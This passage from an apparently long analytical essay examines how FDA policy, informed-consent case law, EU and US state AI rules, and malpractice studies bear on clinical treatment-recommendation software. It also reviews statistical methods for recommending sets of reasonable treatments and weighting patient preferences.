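FDA adopted a policy of enforcement discretion in January 2026. It still holds that a specific treatment directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the policy gives developers the same result as an exemption, except that FDA can withdraw the policy. FDA made the change without asking for public comment and dropped its earlier statement that a single output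 may increase automation bias.

Much now depends on the meaning of "clinically appropriate", which, as Covington points out, FDA did not define. FDA itself applies the term loosely in one example, a program that assigns each patient with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a surgical spine specialist. For many of these patients, both pathways are reasonable, and the choice depends on how they feel about surgery. If FDA accepts a single pathway for back pain, a company could ask for the same leniency for a program that tells the surgeon only "refer for total knee replacement". Read literally, the condition rules that program out, because exercise is also clinically appropriate for our patient.

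Another example is a program that recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences. A developer could fairly argue that these preferences leave only one appropriate option if the patient stated them, but not if the software inferred them.

The 2022 policy gave companies a stronger reason to show alternatives, but it relied on a doubtful reading of the statute. The 2026 condition is better in principle because it permits a single recommendation only where the patient has no real choice. But it will protect patients only if FDA applies it more strictly than the agency's back-pain example suggests.

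### Two ranked lists with different results

Two nearly identical examples in FDA's guidance show that offering several options doesn't make software exempt. One program is for cancer and the other is for depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, then give the physician a ranked list of authorized treatments.

The cancer program is exempt because it gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings from the drug labels. The depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies or the warnings. A psychiatrist sees several options but can't check why one ranks above another.

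This fourth criterion probably helps patients more than the number of options listed. A surgeon who can see that the knee model has no data on exercise can warn the patient. Developers worry about what they must reveal, and King & Spalding predicted that some would choose full FDA review to protect their trade secrets. The 2026 guidance eases this concern because it calls for a summary of the general approach, with the most relevant information first.

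FDA also softened its position on risk scores. It now extends enforcement discretion to a program that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant to support shared decision-making. Software that predicts death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care remains a device. FDA reasons that physicians making urgent decisions have too little time to check the advice.

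### Software for patients

The exemption covers only software for professionals. If the knee program also showed its recommendations to the patient, that function would be a device even if the surgeon's version was exempt. FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk patient software under other policies. Earlier drafts of the guidance proposed not enforcing them for certain consumer tools, but according to Covington neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version included that proposal.

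Patients are less able than surgeons to check the advice, but stricter rules for software meant for patients give companies an incentive to show the options only on the surgeon's screen. Patients then see the options only if the surgeon shows them the screen.

In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper ties risk to how strongly the software directs its user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software for patients may need tighter controls. The discussion paper does not change policy, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which programs count as devices.

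### Which alternatives a physician must disclose

Physicians' duty to inform patients comes mainly from court decisions about informed consent, not from device law, and it applies whether or not the software is a device.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on a young man's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that medical custom does not determine what physicians must tell patients. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. The physician must also explain the alternatives and the likely result of no treatment. Roughly half the US states use a patient-centered test of this kind, and most of the others ask what a reasonable physician would disclose.

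The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, and had not discussed a caesarean. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. For the knee patient, the weeks of recovery become material once the surgeon knows about her husband, so a standard list of risks would not be enough.

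*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The Supreme Court answered in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a case about a man of 39 who died after fluid built up around his heart. His cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him because she did not think they were indicated. The court held that a doctor need not discuss a treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision that it isn't a reasonable alternative.

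The judges gave an example that fits software well. Suppose ten treatments are possible and the doctor, with that professional support, judges four of them reasonable. The doctor must explain all four, including those they would not choose, but need not mention the other six.

If a recommender lists ten treatments for the knee, the surgeon can narrow the list before discussing it with the patient. If it shows only surgery, but the surgeon also considers exercise reasonable, the surgeon must mention exercise. The patient has a right to hear about exercise even if the company chose to show only one recommendation and FDA tolerates that choice.

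It is hard to say how *McCulloch*, which did not involve software, applies when software leaves out a treatment and the surgeon never thinks of it. The surgeon could argue that the omission was lawful because a responsible body of doctors would also have left the treatment out. The patient could answer that the court left it to doctors' professional judgment to narrow the options, and that nobody exercised that judgment. The patient's argument seems stronger, at least where the software's criteria were hidden or included cost. A model's ranking is not itself a body of medical opinion, although a guideline it is based on may be good evidence of one.

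American courts can also require physicians to mention treatments they don't recommend. In *Matthies v. Mastromonaco* (1999), a doctor had prescribed bed rest for an 81-year-old woman with a broken hip without discussing surgery. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that she was entitled to hear about the medically reasonable alternatives, including those the doctor did not favor. A surgeon there could not justify discussing only one treatment by saying that the recommender showed only one.

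*McCulloch* gives patients less say than McDougall's value-flexible design would. Under the ruling, which risks the doctor must explain depends partly on the patient's values, but the medical profession ultimately decides which treatments are reasonable.

### Human oversight and explanation in Europe

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of most treatment recommenders, but this requirement does not apply yet. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, which is usually the case for software that informs treatment. Under Article 14, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

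An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, surgeons' power to override rests mainly on medical device rules, professional duties and national law. Even in 2028, an override button may not be enough. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, argue that oversight fails if staffing, time pressure or the interface makes critical review unrealistic.

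Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact with people must make sure those people know they are interacting with AI. This duty covers a chatbot that asks the knee patient about her pain, but not a program that only her surgeon uses.

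The Act requires organizations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Both provisions apply only to the uses listed in Annex III, and medical devices come under a different annex. The listed uses include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and the rules for these start on 2 December 2027. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation when a public insurer uses AI to deny her funding for surgery, but not when a surgeon's AI system recommends against the operation.

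### GDPR Article 22 when a physician decides

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

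The word "solely" excludes most treatment recommenders. If the surgeon considers the estimate, examines the patient and discusses the options, a human has made the decision. European regulators require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result, so a surgeon who signs every recommendation without reading it would not meet the requirement.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it to refuse a loan. By analogy, a knee score might qualify if a clinic turned away nearly everyone below a threshold, even if a surgeon signed the letter. How far this reasoning extends to medical advice is uncertain. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* describes UK workshops, held before the ruling, in which participants doubted whether an AI tool's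 report was a "decision" at all. The UK Parliament has since rewritten its provisions on automated decisions, which now refer to decisions without meaningful human involvement and remain stricter for health data.

Article 22 therefore gives the patient little help if she wants her surgeon to plan her care without AI. She may have a better argument under Article 21, which lets people object to some processing of their data, including processing for tasks in the public interest. The clinic can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. If her objection succeeds, her record would be kept out of the model, but the GDPR does not oblige the clinic to offer her another service.

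Italy goes further on disclosure. Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to know that AI is used in their care, even if they never interact with it. The law allows AI to support the choice of treatment but always leaves the decision to the physician. It also forbids using AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds. It does not create a right to refuse AI, although patients can refuse any treatment under an older consent law.

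### Disclosure laws in US states

Among the US states, Texas has the rule that best fits treatment recommenders. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record, but they must review the records AI creates and tell patients that they use it. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the date they first provide that service or treatment, with more time in emergencies. A surgeon at the Austin clinic would therefore have to tell the knee patient about a program that recommended surgery, but these laws would not require the surgeon to tell her that the program can't predict how she would do with exercise. If that limitation is material to her choice, the duty to disclose it has to come from consent law.

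California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information to carry a notice that AI wrote them and instructions for reaching a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. Texas requires disclosure even after human review. Utah requires licensed professionals to disclose their use of generative AI in certain high-risk interactions, which can include personalized medical advice.

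None of these state laws gives patients a general right to refuse AI. Illinois comes closer for psychotherapy, where a therapist needs the client's written consent before using AI for support tasks if the session is recorded or transcribed. The client can therefore in effect refuse AI, but only for that use. Ploug and Holm have argued on ethical grounds for a broader right.

### Does liability discourage overrides?

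A physician who is legally free to override a recommendation may still be afraid to do so, because if the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can show the court that the system recommended something else. Following unusual advice is also risky. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that malpractice law might make physicians avoid AI advice that departs from standard care, because courts tend to favor standard care.

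Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in a 2021 study with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians from four academic hospitals, after exclusions. The Americans stood in for jurors and the physicians for court-appointed experts, whose opinions carry great weight in German malpractice cases. The German adults helped the researchers separate the effect of nationality from that of medical training.

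Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. Ella was harmed in every version, and participants were told that the treatment had caused the harm. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table gives the mean ratings.

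| AI's advice and physician's response | Dose given | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

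All three groups judged the physician more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to their judgments. This matches the 2021 study and is evidence against the fear that jurors would punish physicians for following unusual AI advice.

The results look less neutral if one compares physicians who gave the same dose. American participants rated both the standard and the nonstandard dose 0.42 points lower when the AI had advised against it. Among the German physicians, the gap was significant only for the nonstandard dose, at 0.76 points. So a physician who disagrees with the AI can lose some protection even when the treatment is the same, and for Americans even when it is standard care.

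Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. For the US adults, that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point penalty for rejecting standard advice. The confidence intervals, which are more informative, are compatible with an advantage from accepting nonstandard advice of up to 0.36 points among US adults and 0.67 among German physicians. With only 248 physicians, the study can't rule out that experts favor those who follow the AI whatever it recommends.

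These findings give physicians a reason to hesitate before overriding standard advice, but they don't show that physicians actually hesitate. The participants judged another person's decision after harm had occurred. Every mean rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants found even the least favored decision more reasonable than not, and their ratings were not jury verdicts. The study also covers a single cancer case and leaves out how likely each choice was to cause harm. A physician who expects the AI's treatment to injure a patient has a strong legal reason to reject it, since a malpractice claim requires an injury.

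The experiment also did not vary what Ella wanted, so it did not test the override that matters most for a preference-sensitive decision, in which the physician departs from a recommendation because the patient declines it. If the knee patient hears the risks and alternatives and declines a recommended operation, the surgeon who respects her refusal is following consent law. A juror might see that quite differently from a surgeon rejecting the advice on a hunch.

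Legal expectations may also change as the software spreads. Santangelo and colleagues suggest that courts could one day fault a physician for unreasonably failing to use a validated tool that guidelines recommend, but that adopting a poorly tested one too early could also be negligent. Responsibility may fall on the hospital if it provides no training or monitoring, and on the manufacturer if the software fails despite proper use. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive states more clearly that software is a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. National law still decides whether the physician was at fault.

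A physician's most useful protection is a record of why they overrode the recommendation. Santangelo and colleagues warn that an undocumented override weakens both patient safety and the legal defense. But if the record system prompts surgeons for a reason only when they disagree with the software, overriding takes more work than accepting. Prompting for a brief reason in both cases would remove that imbalance and show whether the patient's wishes played any part.

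## How software can compute a set of reasonable treatments

The FDA's 2026 policy allows a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A program that follows this policy must calculate, for each patient, which treatments are close enough to the best one to stay on the list. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several methods. Most measure closeness on one outcome, such as survival, which is a problem when patients care about more than one.

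### When the best treatment is nearly a tie

A program that always names the treatment with the highest predicted outcome will pick one even if the predictions are 41.2% and 41.0%. A slightly different sample of past patients could have reversed the order. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) shows several algorithms giving the same simulated patient different recommendations after training on the same data. This often happens when treatments have indistinguishable outcomes, and a physician who saw only one recommendation would not know it was arbitrary.

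A set-valued policy is a rule that gives each patient a set of acceptable treatments instead of a single best one. Mathematically, it is a function C that maps a patient's characteristics x to C(x), a subset of the available treatments. The software makes a clear recommendation if C(x) contains one treatment and no recommendation if it contains all of them.

Some existing systems can either name one treatment or defer the whole decision to a clinician. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out that this is a special case of a set-valued policy, in which every set contains either one treatment or all of them. These are the only possibilities when there are two treatments, but with ten, a set-valued policy can rule out seven and leave the clinician with three.

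In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) give two reasons for suggesting more than one treatment. The treatments may be almost equally good, or the data may be too sparse to show which is better. In the first case the patient can safely choose on other grounds, such as side effects, but in the second the patient may unknowingly choose a much worse treatment.

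### Sequences of decisions

Many illnesses require a series of treatment decisions, each of which depends on how the patient responded to the last. Reinforcement learning methods use rewards, such as one for survival, to learn rules for making these decisions. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to learn sets of treatments, building on Milani Fard and Pineau's definitions.

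Tang and colleagues' method starts with a margin, ζ, the share of the best achievable outcome that the designer will give up to offer more choice. If V*(s) is the best expected outcome for a patient in state s, a 5% margin requires an expected outcome of at least 0.95 × V*(s) in every state. They prefer a percentage to a fixed amount because a loss that is tolerable for a fairly healthy patient could be devastating for a very sick one.

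Keeping every treatment whose value is within 5% of the best at each decision can still allow a plan that falls more than 5% short overall. In an invented example, the best plan gives a patient an 80% chance of survival, so the floor is 76%. At the first decision, a second drug stays on the list because it offers 76.5% if the best treatment follows it. At the next decision, the best follow-up to that drug offers 76.5% and another offers 73%. Both stay, because 73% is within 5% of 76.5%. A physician can therefore choose from the list both times and leave her with a 73% chance, well below the floor.

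The mistake was to value the second drug as if everyone would choose perfectly afterwards. Tang and colleagues use the worst-case value instead, which assumes that the physician will always pick the worst treatment on the list:

- V(s) = the lowest Q(s, a) among the treatments a in the set for state s
- Q(s, a) = the immediate reward + γ × the expected V of the next state

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The policy is near-optimal if V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s) in every state. For the invented patient, the second drug has a worst-case value of 73%, so it comes off the first list.

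Allowing more choice later can thus limit the choice available now. Milani Fard and Pineau show that two policies can each stay within the margin but fall outside it when combined. Their search for the policy with the most options in total becomes very slow for large problems and requires a complete model of how patients move between states. An algorithm by Tang and colleagues learns from recorded cases without such a model. Tang and colleagues prove that it settles on a unique answer if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative.

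A small change in the margin can change the list considerably. Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to data from a trial of more than 4,000 people with depression, with remission as the goal. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step of treatment, a margin of zero gave one treatment, 1.5% gave two and 2% gave four. They suggest that a doctor could look at the lists for several margins and use a wider margin when relying more on their own judgment.

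Tang and colleagues tested their algorithm on the records of 20,940 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the program chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died in hospital. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment. Healthier states had more options on average, perhaps because the choice matters less when a patient is stable.

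These sets scored 84.3 and 89.7 points under two statistical methods, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the best single recommendations and 73.1 for the care patients actually received. But the proof does not cover this case, because some rewards are negative and patients can return to an earlier state. The scores also only estimate what would have happened under different care, based on old records.

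The program sometimes treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to doing nothing, which is a reason for caution about those records. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that the outcome is similar either way. Another possible explanation is that physicians give the highest doses to the patients most likely to die, which would make those doses look useless in the data.

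### A single decision

For one-off decisions, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues propose a rule based on the uncertainty of each prediction. For example, a patient might have three possible treatments with these 90% confidence intervals for the chance of improvement: 0.62 to 0.74 for A, 0.58 to 0.70 for B, and 0.45 to 0.57 for C.

The greatest-lower-bound rule finds the treatment with the highest lower limit, which is A at 0.62. It then keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high. It therefore keeps B, whose upper limit is 0.70, and drops C, whose upper limit is 0.57.

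If the intervals are valid for patients like this one, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing a treatment that is truly best. Statisticians call this coverage. It is a modest guarantee, because a list of every treatment would always satisfy it, and "best" refers only to the outcome the model predicts, which here is improvement.

Valid intervals for individual patients are hard to obtain, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues offer a second method based on conformal prediction. This technique normally checks a model against cases with known answers and uses the errors to decide how many possible answers to keep for a new case. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for a past patient, who received only one of them. The method therefore has to guess, and it uses three separate groups of patients:

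1. An algorithm learns from the first group to guess the best treatment for any patient.
2. A model learns from the second group to predict outcomes. It gives each treatment a score, which is the highest predicted outcome among the other treatments minus the treatment's own. Using the midpoints of the intervals, A scores −0.04, B scores 0.04 and C scores 0.17.
3. The program calculates the scores of the guessed best treatments in the third group and finds the threshold that about 90% of them do not exceed. A new patient's set includes every treatment that scores no higher. With a threshold of 0.05, our patient would again get A and B.

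Because the answers are guesses, the usual coverage guarantee no longer applies. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues replace some of the guesses with randomly picked treatments, which tends to raise the threshold and lengthen the lists. Enough randomness restores coverage under certain assumptions, but the amount needed depends on the best treatments, which are unknown, so in practice someone has to choose it.

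### Judging a set by who chooses from it

The benefit of a single recommendation is the average outcome if everyone follows it. The benefit of a set also depends on which treatment the physician and patient pick. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe this with a choice function, which gives the probability that they pick each treatment in a given set.

The true choice function is unknown, so the software has to assume one. It can assume that clinicians choose at random, which gives the set {A, B} a value of 0.66, the average of the midpoints for A (0.68) and B (0.64). This understates the real value if clinicians choose better than chance. It can also assume that clinicians choose as they did in the past. If they prescribed B three times as often as A, the value is 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.65. Guidelines can sometimes provide a third assumption, such as that clinicians always choose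 the lowest dose on the list.

All of these stand-ins are based only on the predicted outcome. Adding C would lower the random-choice value from 0.66 to 0.61, so a developer who tuned the software on this measure would want to leave C out.

### Results in simulations, fertility treatment and trauma care

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues simulated patients so that the right set of treatments was known for each one. Treatments 1 and 2 were equally good for some patients, treatment 3 was best for others, and treatment 4 was never best. The table gives the share of patients for whom each method returned exactly the right set.

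| Method | Two treatments tied | One treatment best | Average number shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single recommendation from a causal forest | 0% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 81% | 100% | 1.62 |
| Greatest lower bound, regression forest | 31% | 18% | 2.64 |
| Conformal, no random guesses | 70% | 99% | 1.49 |
| Conformal, 10% random guesses | 84% | 97% | 1.63 |

A single recommendation can never show that treatments are tied. The greatest-lower-bound rule can, but its performance depends heavily on the model that supplies its intervals. It did well with the linear model, but with the forest model it usually listed too many treatments. In a second simulation with a more complicated pattern, the rule did badly with the linear model too. When treatment 1 alone was best, it returned exactly that treatment for only 11% of patients.

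The fertility data came from 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment before in-vitro fertilization. The software chose among six dose levels to maximize the yield of follicles, the sacs in which eggs develop. For most patients, it listed several acceptable doses. As Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues reduced the share of random guesses, high doses dropped off the lists and middle doses stayed.

This example also shows how a set can help with an outcome the software did not optimize. High levels of the hormone estradiol increase the risk of a dangerous overreaction by the ovaries. Always choosing the lowest dose in the set helped keep estradiol down, and the researchers estimated that it reduced the number of follicles only marginally.

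The software learned from 32,480 accident records whether to give trauma patients a massive transfusion, with survival as the outcome. All the methods had estimated values close to those of the clinicians' decisions, so the data do not show that the software would save more patients. The version that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues selected listed both options for 15% of new patients, leaving the decision to the clinician.

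### What a filter on one outcome removes

The sets so far contain treatments that do well on one outcome. Suppose A causes serious harm in 8% of patients, B in 2% and C in none. We can score each treatment as its midpoint chance of improvement minus w times its chance of serious harm. The weight w is the number of improvements that this patient thinks would make up for one serious harm.

| Treatment | Improvement (midpoint) | Serious harm | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 7 |
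|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.68 | 8% | **0.64** | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.64 | 2% | 0.63 | **0.62** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0% | 0.51 | 0.51 | **0.51** |

A is best for a patient who is fairly relaxed about harm, and B is best for one who weighs harm and improvement equally. C is best for a patient who gives harm any weight above 6.5, but the greatest-lower-bound rule has already removed it. A weight of 7 would be reasonable, given that the knee example at the start used 5 for a serious complication.

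Applying this filter before anyone asks about the patient's values assumes that no reasonable patient would give up that much benefit to avoid harm. The patient then sees two treatments and may believe they are all of her options. Asking about her values afterwards cannot help, because her answers cannot restore C to the list. This illustrates the ethical case for value-flexibility and shows that a list of several treatments can be as inflexible as a single recommendation.

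A safer filter would remove only treatments that are worse than another treatment in every respect. A treatment D with a 0.50 chance of improvement and a 3% chance of serious harm could be removed, since B is better on both. But when there are many outcomes, few treatments are worse on all of them, so the list can become too long to be useful.

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) presents a method that doesn't require weighting outcomes against each other. For each outcome, clinicians state the smallest difference that would matter. With two treatments and two outcomes, the software recommends one treatment alone if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it recommends both.

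We can apply this rule to each pair of our treatments. If a difference of 3 percentage points matters for improvement and 1 point matters for serious harm, all three treatments stay in the set. If the threshold for improvement is 5 points, A drops out, because B is safer and its 4-point disadvantage in improvement no longer counts. But A was the best choice for the patient with a weight of 0.5. Thresholds are easier to agree on than weights, but they are also value judgments.

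Laber and colleagues tried the rule on a schizophrenia trial, using symptoms and body mass index as the outcomes. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, olanzapine controlled symptoms better than the alternatives but led to more weight gain. The software recommended both options for all of them. In a group of 56 patients whose first drug had not worked, it recommended only clozapine for most. The rule treats estimates as exact, so a clear recommendation based on 56 patients warrants some caution.

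They also simulated the effect of using a wrong weight. When two treatments had conflicting effects in only 10% of patients, one fixed weight for everybody worked well unless it was far from the patient's own. When the effects conflicted in 45% or 80% of patients, a weight that was only slightly off could do nearly as badly as a clinician who always picked the worse treatment from the set.

### How to find a patient's weights

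One way to find the weights is to ask the patient to choose between pairs of outcomes. Our patient could say whether she prefers a 68% chance of improvement with an 8% risk of serious harm, or 64% with 2%. If she chooses the second, her weight is above about 0.67. A second choice, between 64% with 2% and 51% with none, would show whether it is also above 6.5. These two answers are enough to match her with A, B or C. As *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) explains, the standard model assumes that each option has a hidden value and people prefer the option worth more to them. Real answers are less consistent than this, and the way the question presents the risks can affect them.

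Alternatively, the software can show which weights favor which treatment and let the patient choose the range that fits her preferences. Laber and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lizotte and others that calculates the best treatment for every possible weight at once. For our patient, it would show A as the best treatment for weights up to 0.67, B from there to 6.5, and C above that.

In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong and Wang (2026) estimate the weight from a questionnaire that might ask patients to rate statements or the importance of activities in their lives. The answers give a number p between 0 and 1, and the software maximizes p × efficacy + (1 − p) × safety. In our example, weights of 1 and 7 correspond to p = 0.5 and p = 0.125. The method handles more than two treatments and estimates p again at each stage. In their example, a college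 student with epilepsy accepts a higher risk of seizures and gives up driving to think clearly, then reverses the decision after moving to the suburbs and needing to drive.

In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) describe a method that can combine questionnaires with other sources, such as choices between hypothetical treatments and ratings of satisfaction. They had in mind a trial for chronic low back pain, where one patient may care most about pain and another about physical function. The method also tracks the uncertainty in the estimated weights. This matters when a patient's answers fit a weight of 0.5 and a weight of 7 equally well. Averaging the corresponding values of p then leads to B, which is the best treatment under neither weight, so it would be better to ask her another question.

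Both methods assume that the record and the questionnaire capture every way patients' preferences are linked to their treatment and its results. Both have shown their advantages only in simulations.

*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) uses clinicians' past decisions to estimate how patients weigh different outcomes, instead of asking the patients. It assumes that clinicians try to do what is best for each patient by the patient's own standards. If the clinicians never asked patients what mattered to them, the estimated weights reflect the clinicians' values instead, which are a poor basis for a preference-sensitive decision.

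A single weight can also misdescribe what someone wants. A patient who accepts any risk of serious harm below 3% and none above it does not trade harm against improvement at a fixed rate. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that software should rule out an unacceptable treatment outright, because a big enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh even a large penalty. Zhao also recommends that researchers vary the weights as a main part of their analysis. If a small change produces a very different policy, they have found a problem with the goal rather than the best treatment.

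### What the sets leave uncertain

All these calculations depend on a fair comparison between patients who received different treatments. Randomized trials assign treatments by chance, but ordinary records reflect physicians' choices, often made for reasons they never wrote down. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues assume that the recorded characteristics account for all such reasons, which nobody can verify from the records alone. Confidence intervals reflect the limited number of patients, not the bias in how they came to be treated. With enough biased data, the software will produce narrow intervals around the wrong values and drop a good treatment.

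*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that software trained on fixed records can overestimate the value of treatments the data barely cover. In the sepsis study, Tang and colleagues generally allowed only treatments that appeared at least five times in the training records for a given state. This precaution is sensible, but a physician can't tell whether a treatment is missing from the list because it did badly or because hardly anyone tried it. Treatments with no data can never appear, so the knee model could not include exercise in a set, however well exercise works.

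The greatest-lower-bound rule has the opposite tendency, since it keeps treatments about which little is known. A new drug whose chance of improvement lies somewhere between 0.20 and 0.90 would easily pass the filter and appear beside A as if the two were comparable.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that treatments are equivalent, because B may be better than A or worse by more than ten percentage points. To show equivalence, researchers would have to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and then show that the true difference is smaller. A screen should distinguish "these work about equally well" from "we cannot tell which works better", because a patient might reasonably choose the cheaper treatment in the first case and ask for more evidence in the second.

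More evidence can also make the rule drop the treatment that suits many patients best. If a much larger study narrowed the intervals to 0.67–0.69 for A and 0.63–0.65 for B, the rule would drop B. The four-point difference would be real, but many patients would accept it to reduce their risk of serious harm from 8% to 2%. A fixed margin does not shrink as data accumulate, but somebody has to choose it. A 5% margin would narrowly exclude B, while a 10% margin would keep it.

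None of these studies tested physicians or patients choosing from the computed sets. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues used stand-ins, and Laber and colleagues assumed in one scenario that clinicians pick the best treatment from the set 75% of the time. More broadly, Zhao finds that most studies of reinforcement learning in health care develop policies from old records and few test them in practice.

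Milani Fard and Pineau tested people in a game where players moved between Wikipedia pages by clicking on words and tried to reach as many pages as possible that contained a target word. Some players saw highlighted suggestions from a set-valued policy. For three of four target words, these players did significantly better than unaided players, and better than the computer alone. With the target "marriage", for example, they averaged 2.63 hits, compared with 1.94 for unaided players and 1.88 for the computer. The researchers would have preferred to study physicians but considered it too costly and difficult. Players also found out within seconds whether a choice had worked, whereas a physician who chooses treatment B may never learn how the patient would have done on treatment A.

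## Experiments on presenting options, benefits and risks

A computed set of treatments helps a patient only if she and her physician choose well from it. Researchers have tested how people choose from manually written lists. Experiments with physicians mostly varied the number of options or how a menu grouped them, while experiments with patients usually kept the options the same and varied the description of benefits and risks.

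### When physicians see a second option

Some physicians who would prescribe a drug if it were the only one available seem to prescribe nothing when a second, similar drug is available too, although the second drug gives them no obvious reason to do so. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed family physicians in Ontario a case about a patient with chronic hip pain from osteoarthritis. The physicians could refer the patient to an orthopedic surgeon, with or without also starting a new drug. Half of them, chosen at random, had one drug to consider, and the other half had two similar ones. The share who chose to start a drug was 72% with one available and 53% with two.

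Redelmeier and Shafir attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between near-equals, which some physicians avoid by starting neither drug. They saw a similar pattern among specialists deciding which patients should have carotid artery surgery first, and among Ontario legislators, who more often voted to close no hospital when they had two candidates for closure. Only 41 legislators took part. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes the researchers' view that such effects are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

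Two later studies gave the hip case to other physicians, with different results. The original finding would be a good argument for software that names a single treatment if it held generally. The table shows the share of physicians who started a new drug.

| Study | Physicians | One drug offered | Two drugs offered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 287 in Ontario | 72% | 53% |
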